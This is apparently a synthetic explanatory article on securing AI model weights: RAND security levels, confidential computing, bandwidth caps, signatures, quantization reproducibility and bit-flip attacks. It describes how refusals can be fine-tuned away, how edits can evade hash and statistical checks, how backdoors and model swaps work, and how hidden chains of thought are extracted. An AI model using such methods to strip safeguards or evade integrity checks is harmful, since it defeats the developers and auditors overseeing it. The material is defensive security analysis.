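# Protecting the inside of AI models: weight security, tampering and internal monitoring

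## What lies inside a model, and what it means to protect it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with the text a user supplies. Developers obtain the weights by training, an automatic process that adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what the developers want. Many safety measures deal only with text. They screen what users send, screen what the model returns, or test the model with difficult prompts. Other work deals with the weights themselves and aims for model-internal integrity, the condition that a model's weights and computation are the ones its developer approved and disclosed.

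### Weights and activations

Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, also counts biases as weights. Biases are constants that the network adds during its calculations. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes an input, so they depend on the request, while the weights stay the same from one request to the next.

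A network small enough to work by hand makes the difference plain. Suppose its job is to decide whether to refuse a request. The input x₁ is 1 if the request concerns a dangerous pathogen and 0 if it does not. The input x₂ is 1 if the request asks for step-by-step instructions. Between the inputs and the output sit two intermediate units, A and B:

A = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = 4A + B

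max(0, …) turns any negative result into zero, and a score above 2 means refusal. The network has seven weights: 1, 1 and the bias −1 for A, 1 and −1 for B, and 4 and 1 for the score. A and B are its activations. For a request for pathogen instructions, A is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, B is 0, and the score is 4, so the network refuses. Changing only the weight of 4 to 1 would lower the score to 1, and the network would no longer refuse.

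| Request | x₁, x₂ | A, B | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless topic, no instructions | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless topic, instructions | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pathogen, no instructions | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pathogen, instructions | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 4 (refuse) | 1 (answer) |

Three of the four outputs are unchanged, so a tester who tried only those three requests would think the two networks were identical. But activation A is still 1 on the dangerous request, so anyone reading A could flag the request even though the network no longer refuses it. Internal monitoring works this way, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property.

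It is also possible to change the weights without changing any output. Doubling the three numbers that feed A and halving the 4 gives the same score for every input. Comparing the two lists of weights reveals the change, but prompting the model never will. The difference is harmless here, but it may not be in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models with identical input-output behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that breaks in unfamiliar conditions.

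Unit A in the toy example is easy to interpret because somebody designed it to have one clear meaning. In trained models, Barez and colleagues explain, a single unit often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated. Trained models are also much larger. In 2024, RAND estimated that a leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage. Someone who has all those numbers is therefore still a long way from understanding them.

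### From training data to a running model

An attacker can interfere with a model as early as its training data, without breaking into anything. Developers gather much of that data from the public internet, so an attacker can publish text and hope that it is collected. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rank poisoned data as the main way someone might corrupt a leading model. They say that outsiders can reach the data for pre-training, the long first phase on a huge body of text, but that tampering with the smaller, mostly private datasets used afterwards generally takes an insider. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker controls some of the training examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model's parameters directly.

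Training then uses data to set the weights. At each step the training program measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which direction to move each weight to shrink the error, and moves it a little that way. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with a smaller set of examples, and it can add a skill or remove a safeguard. Suppose someone fine-tunes the original toy network to give a score of 0 on the request for pathogen instructions. On that request the score equals the weight w that multiplies A, so the squared error is w² and its slope is 2w. With a step size of 0.1, each step replaces w by w − 0.1 × 2w, or 0.8w. Starting from 4, the weight falls to 3.2, 2.56, 2.05 and then 1.64, at which point the network answers the request.

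Whoever changed this weight needed one example and the training rule, but didn't need to know what the weight was for. Real fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and it doesn't require knowing what they do either. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, fine-tuning a model takes far less knowledge and computing power than training one from scratch, and hostile users can use it to strip safeguards from openly released models.

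During training, the system saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at a given moment. A thief can take any of them. Companies also keep copies besides the one used in the public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists internal research models, preview builds for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and weights moved into data centres that a customer controls. An intruder with permission to write to storage can replace the legitimate file with a poisoned model trained elsewhere, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. They worry less about direct edits to the weights, because setting many of them to zero or adding random noise leaves visible traces and a sudden jump in the error compared with earlier checkpoints. This reasoning holds for crude damage, but less well for a targeted edit like the change from 4 to 1 above, which would not affect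 the error on any test set that lacked the one request affected.

Finally, the developer serves the model: computers load the weights into memory and run them on users' requests. The weights are again exposed to copying, this time from the running machines. Live monitoring also takes place at this stage, because the model produces the activations for a user's request only as it processes that request. Someone who controls the server can also tamper with the computation without changing the stored file. In the toy network, subtracting 1 from A during the run makes the network answer the dangerous request, even though all seven weights are intact. For this reason *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems that run on phones, extends integrity beyond the parameters to the computation graph (the sequence of operations the program performs) and the outputs. Barez and colleagues add that if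 the developer keeps updating the weights after release, earlier test results describe an earlier version of the model, not the one that is running.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has long had three goals: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted) and availability (systems work when people need them). Banerjee and Aarne apply these goals to AI and argue that integrity is the neglected one of the three. Their example threats are stealing a model's weights for confidentiality, planting a backdoor (behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present) for integrity, and knocking a data centre offline for availability.

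The three goals do not cover every attack. NIST adds a category for misuse when it classifies attacks on generative models, because a user who gets around a model's refusals has neither stolen nor altered any weights. The goals can also conflict. A service under heavy load may keep running by passing requests to a smaller model without telling customers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as an availability failure that looks like a drop in quality. It is also an integrity failure if customers believe they are using the model that was tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that overloaded providers have given outside evaluators weaker models, or quantized ones (with the weights rounded to save memory), without telling them.

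Integrity has a narrow and a broad sense. Weight integrity, the narrow sense, means that the weights now running are the ones the developer approved. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data, approves the result and serves exactly that file has perfect weight integrity, but the model is compromised and so lacks integrity in the broad sense. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that inspecting the weights cannot verify a model's integrity, because a backdoored model behaves normally except on its trigger, and recommends behavioural testing, digital signatures and records of origin instead. This reasoning is odd, because normal behaviour without the trigger is primarily a problem for behavioural tests. Whether researchers can find a backdoor by examining weights or activations is a separate, empirical question. A signature shows only that a file has not changed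 since someone signed it.

Theft of weights is strictly a breach of confidentiality. The thief leaves the developer's copy unchanged, so every check on that copy will still pass. Much of the literature treats confidentiality separately from integrity and availability, and RAND explicitly excludes the latter two from its report on theft.

Theft should be considered together with integrity because a stolen copy escapes most of the developer's other protections and can help the thief attack the original. Input and output filters, usage limits and account bans all run on the developer's servers, so they don't affect a copy running elsewhere. Refusals trained into the weights remain in the copy, but the thief can fine-tune them away. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things to abuse the model, its architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief might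 infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The estimated cost of running the model in 2024 was less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) observes that legitimate testers can bring out dangerous behaviour that prompting misses entirely by using attacks that manipulate a model's internal state. A thief could use the same techniques on the copy to look for weaknesses that the original shares.

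### Working from outside and from inside

Input-output methods are safety methods that use only the text or actions going into and out of a model. An input filter checks a prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Red-teaming tests a model by trying to make it misbehave, usually through prompts. Monitors that read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer or action, are also input-output methods because they read text. Refusal training is a mixed case. It changes the weights, but developers commonly judge its success from inputs and outputs, by sending harmful prompts and counting refusals.

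Such methods are fast and inexpensive, and they work on models whose internals nobody understands. But according to Barez and colleagues, behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present, not that it is absent. Tests can rule out a capability in the toy network only because it has four possible inputs, all of which can be checked. Internal analysis might do better in principle, though Barez and colleagues acknowledge in the same survey that current explanations of a model's mechanisms are often incomplete and do not by themselves give reliable control.

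What an examiner can do depends on their access to the model. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, while white-box access also covers the weights and activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies access to the chain of thought as "gray-box", but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* classifies it as black-box, so auditors who report the same level of access may have seen different things. Developers can grant white-box access without handing over the weights file, either by having evaluators work on their premises or by providing an interface that returns activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

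Some evidence suggests that deeper access helps auditors. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an auditing game, an exercise in which teams hunt for a flaw planted in a model. A team with the weights and the training data found the flaw, a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The successful team also had the training data, so it is unclear how much access to the weights contributed. The same paper cites a comparison of lie detectors in which white-box probes only weakly outperformed black-box detectors.

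### Five tasks

Protecting a model from the inside breaks down into five tasks, which call for different people as well as different techniques.

| Task | Question it answers | Who must be able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft | Can anyone copy the weights without permission? | Everyone who stores or serves them, including data-centre operators |
| Verifying weights | Are the running weights the approved ones? | The operator, and any customer or regulator who relies on the answer |
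| Finding hidden behaviour | Did someone train in behaviour that nobody disclosed? | Auditors with white-box access, preferably independent of the training team |
| Resisting modification | Do the safeguards survive an attempt to remove them by someone who holds the weights? | The developer, before the weights leave its control |
| Monitoring activations | What is the model computing on this request? | Whoever runs the model, while it runs |

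Practice falls short in the right-hand column. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), in the typical case the model's owner has white-box access, a company deploying someone else's model has logs and prompts but not the weights, and an outside regulator has only inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* found in January 2026 that external evaluators rarely if ever received access to model internals. The developer can examine its own weights, but a customer or regulator who suspects the developer, or one of its employees, of tampering has no independent way to inspect them.

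For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, preventing theft no longer serves a purpose, and the developer cannot monitor activations on other people's machines. Making the model resist modification becomes the developer's main remaining internal safeguard against misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly holds that a worst-case assessment of such a model has to consider the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads the model can also inspect the whole file without asking permission, a level of access that most regulators lack.

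## Keeping weights from being stolen

Nobody can recall a model's weights once copies are circulating. According to RAND's report on theft, copies of one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already circulated by 2024. The two models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. The report also introduced a scale, from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5), that later work uses to describe how well a company guards its models.

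### Attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. Only five are specific to AI. The rest would be familiar to any security department, and include exploiting out-of-date software, stealing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with a supplier's equipment and breaking in with weapons. Some cost very little, such as a $180 product that looks like a USB cable and gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

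Many of these routes work independently, so defending well against one doesn't stop an attacker from using another. A company gains little by hardening its software if it leaves a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server.

The report sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can spend on one operation. Each security level is meant to withstand attackers in the class with the same number and includes the measures of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same five classes.

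| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Scale of one operation | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, best-effort encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
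| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Central storage, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encrypted computation |
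| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but its wording for SL5 is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly" claim to stop most operations. SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, although RAND considers them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

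These levels rest on expert judgement. RAND asked its experts to score how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, then took a rough average. It suspects the scores understate the threat, because most operations by well-resourced states never become public. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but split on the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL1 and SL2 therefore describe common practice, but SL4 and SL5 are closer to design proposals that few people have had the chance to test.

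### The SL5 standard

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 whose members include security engineers from leading AI companies, is trying to change that. In March 2026 it published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a supplement to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The goal is for AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of choosing to. The draft therefore starts with measures that would take any company longer than six months to arrange.

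The draft requires any machine with a network path to a protected model to be in a "Red Zone", a space built to the rules that US intelligence agencies use for secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, shielding keeps radio emissions from carrying information out, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. These protections would be difficult to add to a working data centre, so they need to be planned early. Chips take even more planning. The draft also requires security features in the accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI models. Manufacturers have to design those features in before production starts, so buyers can't wait until the chips are on sale to ask for them.

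The draft also grades every staff job on a five-step scale of sensitivity. Only people cleared for the top step may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Vetting enough people to that level takes years. Private employers also lack a government's powers of investigation, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against the adversaries they have in mind.

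The network inside these buildings has no connection to the outside world. Within it, smaller "Weight Enclaves" hold the protected models and the systems that need direct access to them, such as training and fine-tuning systems. An enclave runs only code that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code interactively there. Each enclave occupies a single site, and large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted physical media. According to the draft, this last rule could make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres.

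A company could hardly run a public chatbot this way. The draft is mainly meant for a developer close to automating AI research itself, for whom using a model internally is worth more than selling access to it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers facilities that only run finished models and is more optimistic. It argues that such facilities can be built to SL5 now with proven technology, using data diodes (one-way data links), fixed software and limited connectivity. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. If the design works, the 2024 verdict on SL5 is out of date for this narrower purpose, but the design still has to be worked out in detail and prototyped.

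### How the main defences work

A researcher who wants to test a model could copy the weights to a convenient machine and run it there, but every copy then needs guarding. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that some developers' weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' laptops. SL2 requires weights to be kept only on servers, and SL3 requires a centrally managed store on dedicated machines. The other defences depend on limiting where weights are stored, since a company can't control or monitor access to copies it has lost track of.

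The researcher can instead use the model through a restricted interface, which takes the test questions, runs the model on the server and returns the answers, so the file never moves. According to RAND, most uses don't need free read access to the full weights. Its experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have that access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Good interfaces ease the conflict because people who lose access to the file can still do most of their work.

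An interface is no obstacle to someone who controls the server itself. Companies encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a processor ordinarily has to decrypt them before it can calculate, and at that point an administrator or an intruder can read them from memory. Confidential computing, the encrypted computation that SL4 requires, is meant to close this gap. In the form that the SL5 draft describes, it works as follows:

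1. When the accelerator starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its internal software, and records what it has loaded.
2. It signs this record with a key embedded in the chip during manufacture.
3. The system that holds the weights checks the signature and the record. If they match an approved configuration, it sends the weights in encrypted form.
4. The accelerator blocks the host computer from the relevant memory, and only then decrypts the weights and computes.
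5. It encrypts any protected data again before the host regains access.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in 2024. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still saw gaps. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on the host's main processor, and commercial systems were not designed to withstand physical attack. An intruder on the host might also leak the weights by combining operations that are each permitted.

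Some jobs require moving the weights, for example to a new data centre. Multi-party authorisation means that no single person can order this. One way to enforce it is to split a cryptographic key between two people so that neither part works alone. Bribing one employee or stealing one account is then not enough, but two people acting together could still steal the weights. Recruiting them may be easier than it sounds. RAND points out that a foreign agency can hide its identity, for example by posing as a group trying to slow AI down when it approaches an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast.

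### Capping the data that leaves

The SL5 draft also covers the case where a thief has got past the other defences and is sending data out. Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how fast data can leave, whatever the software does.

Take a model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte. That is 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a link capped at 10 megabits (10⁷ bits) per second, copying it takes

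8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

Over an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second, the same copy would take 13 minutes. The copy takes nine days only if the thief has the whole capped link. A thief who uses only a tenth of it to avoid notice would need about three months. Rounding each weight to half a byte would cut the nine days to less than five, but would lower the model's quality somewhat. Making the full-size copy take a year, even for a thief with the whole link, would require a cap of about a quarter of a megabit per second.

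Whether a company can work under such a cap depends on how much legitimate data has to leave. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 10 megabits per second carries about 300,000 tokens every second, which is ample for a research team. A popular public service might need a hundred times as much, and at that cap a thief could copy the weights out in a little over two hours. Thiergart and colleagues say the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. They suggest reducing those outputs by processing results inside the enclave, for instance by removing the chain of thought from answers before they leave. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, some calling them extremely useful and others ineffective and harmful to normal work, possibly because they were picturing different amounts of traffic.

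A bandwidth cap slows theft, which helps only if somebody notices the theft, so the draft also requires monitoring of outgoing traffic. The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building or stealing a second copy stored elsewhere. It also doesn't protect small secrets, since a ten-kilobyte file describing a new training method would pass through the 10-megabit link in less than a hundredth of a second.

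### Distillation and leaked insights

Competitors can also gain from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a more capable one. RAND includes this among its 38 attack vectors because it counts mimicry as well as copying. Unlike a thief who copies the weights, the competitor collects answers that the model gives to what look like ordinary customers.

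In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale since late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies described millions of exchanges with the models, spread across accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection. Some prompts asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to extract its hidden chain of thought, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on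 China's AI development.

Usage limits on each account do little to stop distillation. Anthropic earlier reported 16 million exchanges with its Claude models from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which need not look unusual for a busy customer. Among other remedies, the agencies propose subtly altering answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who are wrongly flagged would get worse answers and have no way to know it. Secretly altering answers would also damage integrity, much as an unannounced switch to a weaker model does.

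A distilled model is usually not as good as the original, as White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in an April 2026 memorandum, reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Someone with the stolen weights, by contrast, has the original model.

Algorithmic insights are a third kind of asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define them as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Weights can be kept in one guarded place, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and some of the most valuable are short enough to reveal in a chat at a party. The report identifies 44 attack vectors for them, including a few with no real counterpart for weights, such as drawing a researcher out in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder.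 The central defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the highest levels, this is combined with travel restrictions and a ban on remote work, which would change how a research company operates far more than securing its weights does.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model, which will become outdated. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computing power and engineers to apply it. Employees are an obvious route for such losses. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two companies in China, as Axios noted in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

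### What developers have said about their own security

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the leading developers' security levels were not publicly stated. She estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She gave no company-by-company evidence for this.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reviewed in 2025 two of the plans that developers had published for future, more dangerous models. Google DeepMind planned to reach Security Level 2 (SL2) for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. By RAND's definitions, that level would not stop a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee. Nevo read OpenAI's plan as committing to no concrete security measures, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly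 more likely.

Nevo is the first author of RAND's 2024 report and Thiergart helps to lead the SL5 Task Force, so both know the subject well, but they were also arguing for more investment in it. Their assessments are more than a year old, and companies may have improved their security or revised their plans since. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 implies that the leading developers could not yet operate at SL5 in March 2026. Nevo says they might not reach that level unaided, because a company bears only part of the harm that a theft would cause, and one that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that don't.

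### Corruption without theft

Even if a developer did all of this and no copy of its model was ever stolen, an insider or a poisoned dataset could still corrupt the model. A cap on outgoing data would not prevent this, because the harmful data is coming in. Encrypted computation would protect the weights even if they were already corrupted. Requiring two people to approve an action helps against a lone insider, but only if the rule covers changes to the model and its training data as well as copying.

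The SL5 draft does aim to protect integrity. It requires incoming data to stay in an isolated area until it passes screening, though Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart also argued that sabotage becomes more attractive as rivals catch up, because a country whose models are already as good has less to gain from stealing its competitor's models but could still gain from damaging them. The developer may have little commercial reason to look for such damage. In Nevo's example, a foreign power plants a backdoor for use in wartime, which doesn't affect the company's profits during peacetime.

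## Checking that the running weights are the approved ones

An operator can use hashes and signatures to check whether anyone has changed a model by comparing only about a hundred bytes. Software companies have long used them to protect their downloads. The operator could instead compare every weight with a trusted copy, but that would be slow with a terabyte of weights on hundreds of machines, and the trusted copy would need guarding too.

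### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, its digest. A very simple one for the toy network multiplies each of the seven weights by its position in the list and adds the results. For the original weights (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 4, 1) this gives

1×1 + 2×1 − 3×1 + 4×1 − 5×1 + 6×4 + 7×1 = 30.

Changing the 4 to 1, the edit that made the network answer the dangerous request, lowers the total to 12, so anyone who had written down the 30 would notice. But an attacker can easily change the network without changing the sum. Lowering A's bias from −1 to −2 and raising the 4 to 4.5 leaves the total at 30, and the network now answers all four requests. Cryptographic hash functions make such changes much harder to hide. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 256-bit digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest as a given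 one.

A digest stored next to the file is little use if an intruder can replace both. Signatures deal with this by using two linked keys, a private one that the developer keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models, describes how this works in Sigstore, a framework for signing software:

1. The developer computes the digest of the approved file.
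2. It signs the digest with its private key and publishes the signature.
3. Whoever is about to load the file computes the digest again.
4. They check with the public key that the signature belongs to this digest, and load the file only if it does.

If an intruder carries out a model swap, the poisoned replacement has a different digest. The intruder can't sign it without the private key, so the last step fails. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints the most promising defence against swaps and want developers to verify them at every stage of development.

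This defence has weak points. An insider who can use the private key can sign the replacement weights, and an intruder who controls the loading program can remove the check. An old checkpoint from before the developer trained in safeguards may still have a valid signature, so the loader must also check that the version is the right one. And if training put a backdoor into the model, the signed weights will contain it and still pass the check.

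Signing has also spread faster than signature checking. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue in a format that covers the hash of every file in a model's directory, but operators still have to set up download verification by hand. Checking large models is also slow. A processor that hashes two gigabytes a second needs more than eight minutes for a one-terabyte model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to check such models at every stage, and proposes hashing them on the accelerators that run them.

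### What runs besides the weights

Publishers often sign a model's weights but not the files that accompany them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that templates (which arrange a conversation into the form a model expects), wrapper code and metadata often change after signing, so an attacker can alter them without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack the paper demonstrates. Open model hubs rarely do this because they treat templates as code that people should be free to edit. The computation graph needs the same protection. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) point out in *ShadowLogic* that someone can alter the graph without changing the weights or any checksum of them, and they recommend hashing or signing the full graph.

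All this assumes that the operator runs the files the developer signed. People who run open models on their own computers usually don't.

### Quantized copies

They use a quantized copy, often one made by a third party. For example, a block of four weights might be 0.31, −0.12, 0.70 and 0.04. A quantizer can store each weight in four bits as a whole-number code from −8 to 7, with one scale for the block. With a scale of 0.1, the codes are 3, −1, 7 and 0, which stand for 0.3, −0.1, 0.7 and 0. Three of the four weights have changed for a legitimate reason, but the new file's digest is unrelated to the one the developer signed.

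*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that if whoever quantizes the weights signs the new file, the signature proves only who made it. Someone who adds a backdoor to the quantized copy can also sign it validly. To confirm that the copy was faithfully made from the approved weights, a checker has to repeat the quantization and compare digests.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a popular format for quantized models, on the hosting site Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 198 that contained model files, none recorded everything a checker would need to reproduce them. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, and only a record of the software environment was missing, because the format has no field for it. Despite the incomplete records, someone willing to guess the environment might still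 be able to reproduce many of the files.

To see what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from a publisher that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced one file. After they added two undisclosed details, seven of the eight matched the originals bit for bit on an x86 processor, the usual type in PCs and servers. The eighth, which came from an older release of the software, never matched.

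One of the two details was rounding. To choose a scale, the software repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Some compiled versions round after each operation, while others round only once, after the addition. For example, a machine that keeps only two digits could compute 1.1 × 1.3 + 0.03 in either way. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.46, which rounds to 1.5. If it rounds the product first, 1.43 becomes 1.4, and adding 0.03 gives 1.43, which rounds to 1.4. Real machines keep many more digits, but when two scales fit the original weights almost equally well, as 0.1 and 0.101 do in the block above, a tiny difference can change which one the software chooses.

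The other detail was the mix of precisions. A label such as "Q4_K_M" refers to a standard mix, but for some models the publisher had stored certain parts more precisely than the standard, without mentioning it on the model's information page.

Calibration adds a further difficulty, because many quantizers use a file that records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one such file from the same text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The typical difference was about one part in 18,000, yet using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (arrays of weights). Anyone checking the weights therefore needs the publisher's own calibration file.

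### Honest differences and tampering

When a rebuild fails to match, the size of the differences can help identify the cause. A slightly different scale slightly changes every weight in a block. With a scale of 0.101 instead of 0.1, the first weight above becomes 0.303 instead of 0.3. If someone changes that weight's code from 3 to 4, the weight moves a full step, to 0.4.

Liu and Tsai measured how rebuilding and tampering change the weights in a 4-bit copy of a model with 1.5 billion weights. An honest rebuild in a different environment changed 0.22% of the weights, by a median of 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in their tensor. One-step tampering moved each affected weight by a median of about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as far. Counting the weights that have moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations therefore exposes tampering if it affects enough weights. When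 the checker knew which two environments it was comparing, the test reliably caught tampering with 0.02% of the weights. With five possible pairs of environments to allow for, it reliably caught tampering only once 0.2% of the weights were affected, so about two million edits to this model could go undetected.

A second test measures the largest single change and catches a few big edits. An attacker who chooses edits carefully can evade both tests. Liu and Tsai altered the model's next word on two of three test prompts by making small changes to the numbers that represent a single word, without triggering either test.

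They therefore recommend making honest rebuilds identical, so that any difference is evidence of tampering. Turning off the merged operation takes one compiler setting. With the operation off, two types of processor produced identical files in all four formats tested, and the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by only 0.06%. As of September 2026, this setting was not the default in llama.cpp, the program that makes these files. Whoever quantizes the model would also sign a manifest with the digest of the source weights, the recipe, the calibration file and the build environment. Other parties would repeat the work and publish their results in a log that nobody can edit, so ordinary users would only need to read the log.

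Rebuilding only a random sample of blocks would take less work. If someone has altered m of a file's N blocks, checking k random blocks has a probability of about 1 − e^(−km/N) of finding at least one altered block. If 0.2% of the blocks are altered, 2,300 checks give a 99% chance of finding one. If only one block in a file of a million is altered, even 10,000 checks give only a 1% chance. Sampling is therefore weakest against small, targeted edits, which the statistical tests also miss.

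Even an exact rebuild doesn't show that the original weights are safe. An attacker can prepare them to become harmful only once they are quantized, so the rebuild will match even when the quantization was done honestly. Liu and Tsai also studied only one quantization program and mostly one family of models. Checking is easier for a developer that quantizes its own models, since it can keep the records and sign both the original and quantized versions. It is hardest for open models that strangers repackage.

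### Bits that flip in memory

Once the loader has checked a file, it copies the weights into memory, where a hardware fault or an attacker can still change them. The smallest change is flipping one bit. An 8-bit weight stores a whole number from −128 to 127. Its leftmost bit, the sign bit, counts for −128, and the others count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the sign bit of 64, which is stored as 01000000, gives 11000000, or −128 + 64 = −64. Flipping the rightmost bit instead gives 65, a change that would rarely matter. If the toy network stored its weights this way, a sign flip would turn its weight of 4 into −124, and the network would stop refusing.

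*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how carefully chosen bit flips affect larger models. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Measure | Before | Chosen flips | After | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | Accuracy with ten classes | 95% | 500 | 10.1% | Rahaman and colleagues |
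| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model | MMLU score | 70.0% | 160 | 37.0% | Rahaman and colleagues |
| OpenVLA, a robot-control model | Simulated tasks completed | 88% | 3 | 0% | Gao and colleagues |
| π₀, a robot-control model of another design | Simulated tasks completed | 70% | About 100 | 0% | Gao and colleagues |

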